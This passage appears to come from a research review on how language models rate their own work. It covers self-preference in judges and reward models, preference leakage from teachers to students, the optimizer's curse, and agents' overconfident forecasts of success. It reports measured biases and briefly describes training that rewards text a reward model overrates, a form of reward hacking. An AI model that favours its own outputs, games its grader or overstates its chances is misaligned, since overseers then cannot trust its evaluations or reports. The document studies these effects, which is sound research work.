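(The ranges cover the three measures of confidence, averaged over the six models.)

If these were the models' real answers, the calibration results are the strongest evidence in the paper. A model with a correct idea of its own record should be better calibrated when it knows an answer is its own. These models were worse calibrated, so a large part of the extra confidence they had in answers labelled as their own was unjustified.

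The maths results only partly fit the prediction that the gap should shrink when a model can check the answer. Labelling an answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised Gemma 3 27B's confidence by only 2 or 3 points, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "true" by 37 points, although a model of that size should be able to check school maths. A small gap can also mean that a model was already close to 100% confident under both labels.

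In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used answers that the model had actually given. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some trials the model also received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy.

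Without advice, Gemma had no new evidence the second time, so by Bayes' rule its confidence should not have changed. Its average confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when the answer was visible, and in that case Gemma never changed its answer.

Gemma's record can't justify those 21 points. Its first confidence already reflected the information it had about the city, and the hidden trials show that it could reach about the same confidence again from the question. When the answer was shown, the only new information was which option Gemma had picked.

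The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma departed from that answer 33% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31%). In the original experiment, it had departed from its own visible answer only 13% of the time. A rational reasoner would tend to depart less often from another model's answer than from its own, because only the other model's answer is new evidence. This is one of the clearest cases of self-directed bias so far, though it may reflect a habit of staying consistent more than a high opinion of itself. Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. When its answer was hidden, such advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

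The effect was weaker when the model could easily check the answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its right answers with wrong ones. It abandoned 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right ones. It should have abandoned nearly all the wrong answers on a question this easy, but some of the advice may have supported them.

### The author or the turn

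Moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's turn changes what the model has to do next, as well as who seems to have written the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes in one turn or the other. A model will typically correct a user who asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, but if the 3 is in the assistant's turn, the model may stop there. Across 14 models without reasoning training, moving the mistake into the assistant's turn reduced the rate of correct final answers by 64.5% on average.

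A difference in track record can't justify this when the mistakes are so easy to check. But Tsui only let the models continue, without asking them whether the answer was right. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89% of the gap, so the models could usually find the error once prompted to look. Tsui traces the problem to training conversations in which assistants almost never correct themselves. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, showed little or no gap.

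Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship because the design cannot separate the two. The MMLU experiment needs the same caution, since part of the extra confidence may come from a habit of standing by whatever is in the assistant's turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that merely stating who wrote something changed models' ratings little. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the output and the output was in the model's own turn.

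Ignorance may matter more than either explanation when models fail to catch mistakes they really made. Tsui presented models' own errors to them as the user's, and the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

### Favour that follows a name

Researchers can also change a model's belief about which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* asked models to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word in a list of good and bad words. A choice counted as self-preferring if it paired the model's own name with a good word or the rival's name with a bad one. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o made self-preferring choices 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini.

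When the researchers used GPT-4o through the developer interface, these figures dropped to 51% and 53%, no better than chance. The website apparently gives the model a hidden instruction that begins by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the developer interface does not. Without that instruction, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

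The researchers then added one sentence telling each model who it was, either truthfully or with the rival's name:

| Model and comparison | Favoured its real name when told the truth | Favoured its real name when told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

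The models also favoured the name Kingo when told that they were Kingo, a model the researchers had invented. Kingo had no reputation in the training data, so reputation cannot explain the preference. The models also favoured the company behind their assigned name and, more weakly, its chief executive.

These percentages exaggerate the strength of the preference, because the models had to choose a name for every word and even a slight preference can decide every choice. They also don't measure overestimation, because there is no correct answer to whether "love" belongs with GPT or Gemini.

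Product ratings give a better idea of how large the effect is. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. Across similar tests with job candidates, security software and chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons, but never by more than about half a point.

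The sentence "You are Gemini Flash" contains no evidence about a chatbot's safety, so a rational rater would give the same scores under either name. The models may have been playing the part of a company's assistant, which would have changed their reports but not their beliefs. Either way, a developer can prevent this kind of favouritism by leaving out the names.

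## Reward models that favour text from their own model family

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text. The reward model normally gets no label identifying who wrote an answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained reward model still favours text from the model it started as.

### Ranking the same eight answers

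Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on Qwen, Meta's Llama and Tulu, a version of Llama that their institute had trained further. Each reward model scored answers from eight language models to 977 chat prompts. Reward models use different scales, so the team converted the scores for each prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks.

The answers probably differed in quality, but the comparison is still valid because every reward model ranked the same answers. Suppose Tulu-based reward models rank Tulu's answers 3.0 on average and Qwen's 4.0, where 1 is best, while Qwen-based ones rank Tulu's 3.4 and Qwen's 3.6. Both groups prefer Tulu's answers, perhaps because they are better. Only the difference between the groups counts as favouring their own family. The Qwen-based models rank Qwen's answers 0.4 places higher than the Tulu-based models do, and Tulu's 0.4 places lower.

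In the real data, all three groups of reward models favoured text from their own family. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant, and show its size only in a bar chart. The significance is easy to overstate because reward models in the same group share a starting model and often their training data, so the result is effectively based on three families, two of which are related.

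The team also checked whether the lean came from the preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used to train a reward model. They used two collections, Skywork and one made for Tulu that includes answers written by Tulu. Reward models trained on the Tulu collection did rank Tulu's text higher than those trained on Skywork did. But among reward models trained on the same collection, each group still favoured text from the family it was built on, so the starting model matters as well as the preference data.

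### Judges that taught the contestants

A judge can also be related to a model through the text that model was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each teacher's answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers to two sets of general requests.

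In one comparison, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8% and its own 63.2%. The two judges' shares for their own students add up to 118.3%, when judges that agreed would reach exactly 100%. The leakage score measures how far each judge's figure for its own student is above the two judges' average for that student, as a proportion of that average:

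leakage = ½ × (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) ≈ 18.4%

A score of 18% therefore means about nine extra percentage points of wins from each judge. The table gives the scores averaged over both sets of requests:

| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

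Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, their judgments showed that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial, because two judges with the same preferences would also score zero.

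Leakage fell as the judge and teacher became less closely related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it dropped from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are close relatives of the teachers. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. This suggests that coming from the same company's model family matters little unless the models also have similar preferences. However, the older judges were also weaker, which could also explain their low score, since a judge that votes at random has a leakage score of zero.

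Using judges from other companies may not prevent leakage. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes an evaluation system in which no judge scores a model from its own vendor. That rule would still allow GPT-4o to judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### Four explanations for a family lean

The simplest explanation for this preference is that the family writes better text. Comparing reward models on the same answers removes the effect of quality only if they all detect it equally well, and they may not. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the best Qwen-based ones scored 72% on maths, while much larger Llama-based ones scored 70%. If Qwen also wrote better maths answers, a Qwen-based reward model could be right to rank those answers higher than other reward models do. This probably matters less for general chat.

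A reward model may also favour text from its own family because it learned its standards from the same training text, or the same human choices, that shaped the model being judged. The check with two preference collections covers only the last stage of training, so the difference between the groups still includes everything the starting model learned earlier.

The reward model may also favour its family's text because that text is more predictable to it. Wataoka and colleagues found that some LLM judges prefer more predictable text. Or the reward model may recognise the source and give it extra credit. In regressions of judges' scores on human scores, a term for the family can reflect any of these causes.

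Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, while guessing would get about 50%. A small classifier trained to identify which of three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time. The students' answers carried clear marks of their teachers, so a judge could still respond to those marks even though it could not identify their source.

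In a further experiment, leakage fell when Qwen3-8B rewrote the answers to remove some of those marks, one kind at a time, while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing the style reduced it only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Style seems to account for part of the leakage, although rewriting every answer with one model may also have blurred real differences in quality.

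The following comparisons would separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result if it is the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | Compare answers that outside raters consider equally good | The lean disappears |
| Shared training data | Retrain the starting models without the shared text and choices | The lean disappears |
| Predictable text | Compare answers that are equally predictable to the reward model's starting model | The lean disappears |
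| Favour for the family as such | Keep the answer fixed and change only its stated author | The score follows the name |

The explanations can overlap. For example, shared training data can cause a preference for predictable text, so removing either might remove the same preference for the family's own text. If the score changes with the family name attached to the text, that would also need a further check, because a family's reputation can be real evidence of quality. Neither team ran the whole set of comparisons.

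### A scorer with no notion of itself

If a developer trains a language model using a program that gives an answer one point for every bullet point, the model will learn to write lists, and the program will then rank that model's answers above all others. The program would show a strong preference for its own family without any self-directed bias, because its scores don't depend on who wrote the answers.

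Real reward models acquire preferences in a similar way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the Skywork data. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

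The training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other evidence should choose the list every time, for the same reason that a judge with a 70% record should always vote for itself. The reward models' stronger preference for lists may therefore not be a mistake, and people mostly agreed with them about lists. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time. They would overrate a model family that used more jargon, even if they had never seen its text.

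### How choosing by score creates overrating

Selecting the answer with the highest score can favour an overrated answer even if the scorer doesn't favour any model family. Van den Steen (2004) makes this argument about people in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*. Someone who chooses the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them.

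Suppose three projects each have a 50% chance of success. Everyone thinks one has a 40% chance, one 50% and one 60%, but people disagree about which is which. Their beliefs are right on average, but everyone chooses the project they rate at 60% and so overrates their choice by ten percentage points. They also expect to do better than anyone who chose differently. Van den Steen calls such people rational because each acts correctly on their own prior. They fail the stricter standard of Benoît and colleagues, which also requires correct priors.

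Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the same thing happens to anyone who takes noisy estimates at face value and picks the highest, even when the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

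For a reward model, suppose that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scoring error independently does the same:

score = quality + error

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is quality:

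expected quality = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2

The chosen answer is therefore worth about 1.25, and the other 1.25 points are error. The more answers there are to choose from, the larger the error gets:

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen one | Its average quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
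| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Choosing by score still works even though the score itself is wrong, because an answer worth 1.25 is much better than an average one.

### The rational correction

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayes' rule before choosing. Here that means halving every score, just as someone who trusts their prior and their impression of a test equally should settle halfway between the two. Picking the highest adjusted score doesn't cause overrating, because each adjusted score equals the expected quality of the answers that receive it. A rational reasoner with a correct prior would therefore not be disappointed on average, however many answers it chose from.

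If all the scores are equally reliable, halving them doesn't change which answer wins. But when reliability differs, the less reliable scores should shrink more, which can change the winner. For example, an answer that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.0. Another that scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

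A reward model's bias toward its own family needs a separate correction. If the model adds 0.5 to the score of every answer from its own family, it will pick that family's answer in about 60% of comparisons with equally good answers from elsewhere. Halving the scores doesn't remove this preference. The developer has to subtract the 0.5 first, and needs independent judgments of the answers to measure it.

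Li and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4 as judge and human verdicts as the standard. They subtracted the judge's rate of wrong verdicts against its students from its rate of wrong verdicts in their favour, and the difference was 17.8 points. Telling the judge to be impartial left it at 18.3. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate set of similar cases reduced it to 7.3. (The measure can be above or below zero for an unbiased judge if one side deserves to win more often.)

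Selection can also produce what looks like self-preference. Suppose two models each write 16 answers and submit the one that their own scorer ranks highest. The scorers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Both submitted answers are worth 1.25 on average, but each scorer gives its own choice an average of 2.5 and the rival's only 1.25, because picking the highest score favours answers that the scorer overrates. Each scorer would rate its own choice higher about 80% of the time. Correcting for this requires knowing that the rival's answer was also the best of 16.

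### What happens in training

A common way to train a language model on a reward model's scores is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × drift

Halving every score in this formula has the same effect as doubling β, so the rational correction keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. A developer who leaves out this correction will reward the model for errors in the scores as if they were quality.

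In the example with normal distributions, this would exaggerate the progress but not reverse it, since quality keeps rising by half as much as the score. Real training can do worse, because the model can learn to write text that the reward model overrates. If every empty paragraph adds 0.2 to the score and reduces the quality by 0.1, then ten of them raise the score by 2 and make the answer worse by 1. Halving the scores was the right correction for ordinary answers, but training has changed the answers, and halving would now count this loss as an improvement of 1.

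A constant family bonus, by contrast, has no effect on this kind of training. If every answer the model writes gets an extra 0.5, the differences between its answers stay the same, so the best policy does too. Favouring the family causes problems when some answers show more of the family's style than others, or when developers use the scores to compare different models.

A reward model from the same family may even be the better teacher. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with 17 different reward models and measured its average result on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training:

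| Reward models | Score on the reward-model benchmark | Result when picking the best of 16 answers | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Tulu-based, trained on similar prompts | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three Llama-based | 69 to 73 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| One Tulu-based, trained on reversed preferences | 6 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The best-of-16 results come from a different mix of tests, so they are comparable only with each other.)

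The Llama-based reward models were better at picking among finished answers but much worse for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model and the model in training, even though Tulu and Llama share the same base model. They do not establish how the mismatch makes training worse, and the result comes from only three reward models. Still, it is a reason not to reject a reward model related to the model in training just because it slightly favours text from their shared family.

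### Models trained on their own grades

In 2024, researchers introduced self-rewarding language models, which write several answers, grade them and then train on the grades. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method improved the model's answers but not its grading. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, also trained the model to grade.

The original models scored answers out of five, which often produced ties. Garg and colleagues instead asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. On a benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones, this raised the share of pairs that Llama 3 8B ranked correctly from 32% to 69%. The method may partly measure something besides correctness, because Llama 3.2 1B ranked 88% of the maths pairs correctly and the larger Llama 3 8B only 55%.

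Garg and colleagues then had models write several answers to each prompt, score them this way and train on the resulting preferences. The trained models did about as well as models trained on a leading reward model's preferences. Self-grading can therefore be useful even if a model overrates its own answers, because overrating them all equally doesn't change their ranking. A model's grades also seem to pass on less of its taste than its text does. In the leakage experiment, student models trained on a teacher's verdicts had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for those trained on its answers.

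Mistakes that the model repeats do not cancel out. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times and gives its most common answer 70% of the time. The most common answer is right for 70 questions, so the model's 70% agreement with itself is a calibrated measure of confidence. For the other 30, it gives the right answer only 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%.

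Suppose the model now grades its answers by solving each question again, so that its most common answer gets the best grade. Training it until it always gives that answer raises its accuracy from 55% to 70%, but raises its agreement with itself from 70% to 100%. If that agreement is treated as confidence, the model is 30 points overconfident. The training has also removed the variation between answers that had shown which ones were likely to be wrong.

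## Predicting success before and during a task

An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, may need to decide whether to start a task and later whether to continue. To do so, it has to judge its chances of success before it has an answer to grade. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on such forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

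### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and stated the probability that it would solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that a failure would have very serious consequences. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations.

Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate, so every model failed the average test. Most models' forecasts were still better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, and their forecasts seemed to separate the two kinds of task better, but the Llama and GPT models showed neither trend.

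A model that has never seen its own results on a benchmark has to predict them from how well it thinks it does on similar tasks. It could overestimate itself without being biased, for two reasons. First, it can't see the tests its code must pass, which may be stricter than it expects. Second, Barkan and colleagues switched off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning so that the models could not solve the tasks while forecasting. A forecast that was too high for a model without reasoning might have been right for the same model with it. If the problem is only a mistaken prior of this kind, experience should reduce the overestimate.

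### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment gave the models that experience. Each model received nine contract offers in turn, each for one coding task. It estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for solving an accepted task and lost $1 for failing. It saw the result and its total profit before the next offer.

Barkan and colleagues used only tasks from the first experiment that every model had solved (271) or every model had failed (193). They built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so that each contract had a 50% chance of success whatever had come before. They adjusted the sequences slightly for the two newest models. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining them all. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

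Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but it didn't get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average forecast fell to 50%.

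### Rational decisions from inflated forecasts

Someone who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a better than even chance of success, while someone who dislikes losses should demand better odds. Barkan and colleagues therefore looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts each model accepted from those it declined, at each level of profit so far. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high.

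They also used the thresholds to work out how much each model disliked losing. A decision-maker whose confidence is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose the threshold is 70% when profit is zero, and count the value of gaining $1 as 1:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (value of losing $1) = 0

Losing $1 then has a value of −2.3, so a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which is why a small drop in their forecasts could lead to a large drop in acceptances.

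The evidence for rationality is weaker than it may seem. Barkan and colleagues point out that the value they calculated always rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but their formula guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%. A model that accepts every contract also fits a low threshold perfectly, whatever its forecasts are. Finally, each model had to write its forecast before its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision match the forecast.

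### How much eight results should teach

Barkan and colleagues say that many of the models failed to learn, and note that forecasts stayed above 50% even though half the tasks were impossible. But a rational reasoner's forecasts could also stay above 50%.

Suppose a model starts out 80% confident, and that this belief is worth ten earlier results, eight of them successes. Statisticians call this a Beta(8, 2) prior. The model then sees four successes and four failures:

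confidence = (8 + 4) / (10 + 8) ≈ 67%

The model has updated correctly, but its estimate is still 17 points too high. The estimate is also 17 points too high on average across all 512 sequences, including those with more or fewer than four successes, because each extra success raises it by the same amount.

A model that hardly changes its forecast needs a much firmer prior. If the initial 80% is worth n earlier results, the confidence after four successes and four failures is (0.8n + 4) / (n + 8):

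| Earlier results the prior is worth | Confidence after eight new results | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 13 |
| 40 | 75% | 5 |
| 88 | 77.5% | 2.5 |
| 232 | 79% | 1 |

A model whose forecast fell by less than a point would have to give its starting belief more weight than 232 results, which seems hard to justify. Training may give a model a firm idea of how it does on coding tasks in general, but not of the mix of tasks that a new client will offer. The prompt also said that some contracts were very challenging and that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. So the models whose forecasts barely moved probably did fail to learn, although staying above 50% doesn't show that they did.

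Overconfidence is easier to justify in a more selective model, because it sees results only for the contracts it accepts. Suppose it accepts three of the four solvable tasks and one of the four unsolvable ones. It then sees three successes and one failure, so its 80% estimate falls only to 11/14, or 79%, which is close to its 75% success rate on accepted contracts. Only one of the four contracts it declined was solvable. It might have given those a 60% chance, just below its threshold, and it would see no results that could correct that estimate. A model that accepts nearly everything sees nearly all its failures, so missing results can't justify its overconfidence.

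Researchers could also compare each model's forecasts after good and bad records, which would be more informative than the averages. The 512 sequences include both eight successes and eight failures. With the Beta(8, 2) prior, confidence should be 89% after the successes and 44% after the failures. For a model with a prior worth 232 results, the difference would be only about three points.

### Forecasts after every step

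In the third experiment, ten models, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. After each call, it gave the probability that it would eventually succeed. According to the prompt, accurate forecasts mattered more than solving the task.

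All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, AUROC was significantly higher after the task than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

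The direction of these changes is informative because it can separate a mistaken prior from a misreading of the evidence. Let p be a reasoner's initial confidence and a its true success rate. Let R be the average rise in its confidence on tasks that will succeed, and F the average change on tasks that will fail. A rational reasoner can't expect its own confidence to rise, because if it did, it should already be more confident. Since it believes that it will succeed with probability p:

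pR + (1 − p)F = 0, so F = −pR / (1 − p)

But the tasks actually succeed at rate a, so the average change that a researcher sees is:

aR + (1 − a)F = R(a − p) / (1 − p)

R is never negative for a reasoner who reads the evidence correctly, because evidence on average favours the truth. So if the reasoner starts too confident, with p above a, its average confidence should fall.

The invented model from earlier is right 70% of the time but starts out 90% confident. A clean recheck raises its confidence to 94%, and one that finds a fault lowers it to 64%. On average, its confidence rises by 1.2 points on right answers and falls by 10.8 points on wrong ones. The average change across all answers is −2.4 points, which matches the formula.

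The Sonnet models started out overconfident and became more so, which a mistaken prior alone can't explain. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The rise on failed tasks is enough to rule out correct updating, under which F can't be positive whatever the prior or the true success rate.

### What the drift test assumes

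The formula for average change applies to tasks with the same initial confidence, so mixing tasks with different initial confidence can mislead. Suppose a model starts at 95% on half its tasks and at 50% on the other half, and solves 60% of each. If it gets weak evidence on the first half (R = 0.5 points) and strong evidence on the second (R = 25 points), its confidence falls by 3.5 points on the first half and rises by 5 on the second. Its average confidence therefore rises, even though it started too high. Comparing tasks with similar initial confidence avoids this problem. The rule that confidence should fall on failing tasks holds for any mixture.

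Another assumption is that the stated figures express beliefs, but a model might have a habit of sounding more optimistic as it nears the end of a task. Barkan and colleagues let the models decide when to submit their work and carried the last forecast forward. A rational reasoner's confidence shouldn't drift under that arrangement either, so the stopping point is not a problem.

The most important assumption is that the reasoner knows what the evidence means. Suppose a model is 70% confident of fixing a bug and really succeeds 70% of the time. Correct fixes always pass its own quick tests. It thinks that only 20% of wrong fixes would pass them, but in fact 80% do. After a pass, it will be 92% confident:

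0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

The model's confidence rises by 22 points on tasks it will solve and by almost 4 points on tasks it will fail. The rise is smaller on the failed tasks because its tests catch a few of the failures, which reduces its confidence to zero in those cases. The Sonnet models show the same pattern, and here it arises even with a perfectly accurate prior. If the model judged the reliability of its tests correctly, it would be only 74% confident after a pass.

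So the upward drift shows that the initial confidence was not the only error, but the other error could be overestimating how much a passed test proves. That would not require a bias towards the self, since a model might give another agent's work the same undeserved credit.

### Two related tests

The drift test is one of a family of tests. For a rational reasoner with a correct prior, the change in confidence averages zero, even when multiplied by any quantity that depends only on earlier beliefs. Different choices of that quantity give tests for different errors.

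*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the probability the person currently assigns, and it is highest at 50%. For a rational reasoner with a correct prior, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

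If a model's confidence goes from 70% to 80% to 90%, its movement is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, much less than the 0.12 fall in its uncertainty, from 0.21 to 0.09. This can happen to any model on a single task, but if it is the average over many tasks, the model is gaining certainty too easily. A model that starts too high but reads the evidence correctly shows too much movement relative to its fall in uncertainty, as long as its confidence stays above 50%. The test can help separate these two errors.

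The test found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified among more than 3,000 people who forecast political events. But it is not ideal for agents that drift upward, because, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge, other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular outcome. Their test detects movement towards or away from 50%, so a rise from 30% counts as too much movement and a rise from 70% as too little, and the two can cancel out.

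He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the same principle to language models. They use a second model to estimate how strongly the tested model believes something at the start of its reasoning and at the end, and then fit a line:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it across many models in event forecasts, opinions from an online debating forum and predictions of which scientific papers a conference would accept.

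A positive score can also arise without bias. If a model starts with overly cautious forecasts, such as 60% when 80% would be right and 40% when 20% would be right, good evidence will push them further in the direction they already leaned. But this should make the forecasts more accurate, whereas He and colleagues found that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

The score would miss the kind of drift seen in the Sonnet models. If a model adds ten points to every forecast, the whole increase goes into the constant and M is zero. A researcher studying whether agents become more optimistic as they work should look at the constant as well as the slope.

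### Newer models on harder tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. One copy of a model did the work and another copy forecast whether it would succeed. The forecaster saw only the problem and the existing code, part of the work, or the finished fix. In a last version, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the fix. It could read files but not run tests. The table gives the average forecasts:

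| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished fix | Finished fix, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

All three models started too high and became less confident during the task, as the formula predicts for a reasoner with a mistaken prior. But they did so for the wrong reasons, since their forecasts fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the fall between the first and last checkpoints was 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. R was therefore negative, which can't happen to a reasoner who reads the evidence correctly.

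Opus 4.5's average confidence also fell below its true success rate of 27%. A mistaken prior can't explain this either. Under the formula, average confidence can move from p towards a but never past a, because R can't be larger than 1 − p.

The same Claude forecaster that gave 17% near the end of the work gave 61% when it saw the finished fix. It may have judged unfinished work as if it were the final product, or treated any struggle as a bad sign, although solving a hard problem normally involves some. The checkpoint prompt included a question about signs of confusion, which may have encouraged this.

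These results seem to conflict with the upward drift in the Sonnet models' forecasts, but the two experiments measured different things. The Sonnet models forecast their own success while they worked, whereas in the newer experiment a separate copy reviewed the work. An agent may see each completed step as progress even when a reviewer would find reasons for doubt. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't show why the results differ.

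Seeing the finished fix didn't clearly help the models predict success. AUROC was 0.62 before the task and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. A rational forecaster can ignore useless information, so seeing the fix should never make its predictions worse on average. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the forecaster. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the fix, it gave 82%, but the fix failed.

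Of the methods tested, telling the forecaster to look for bugs produced the best calibration. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, so it became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed fixes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but these differences could be due to chance.

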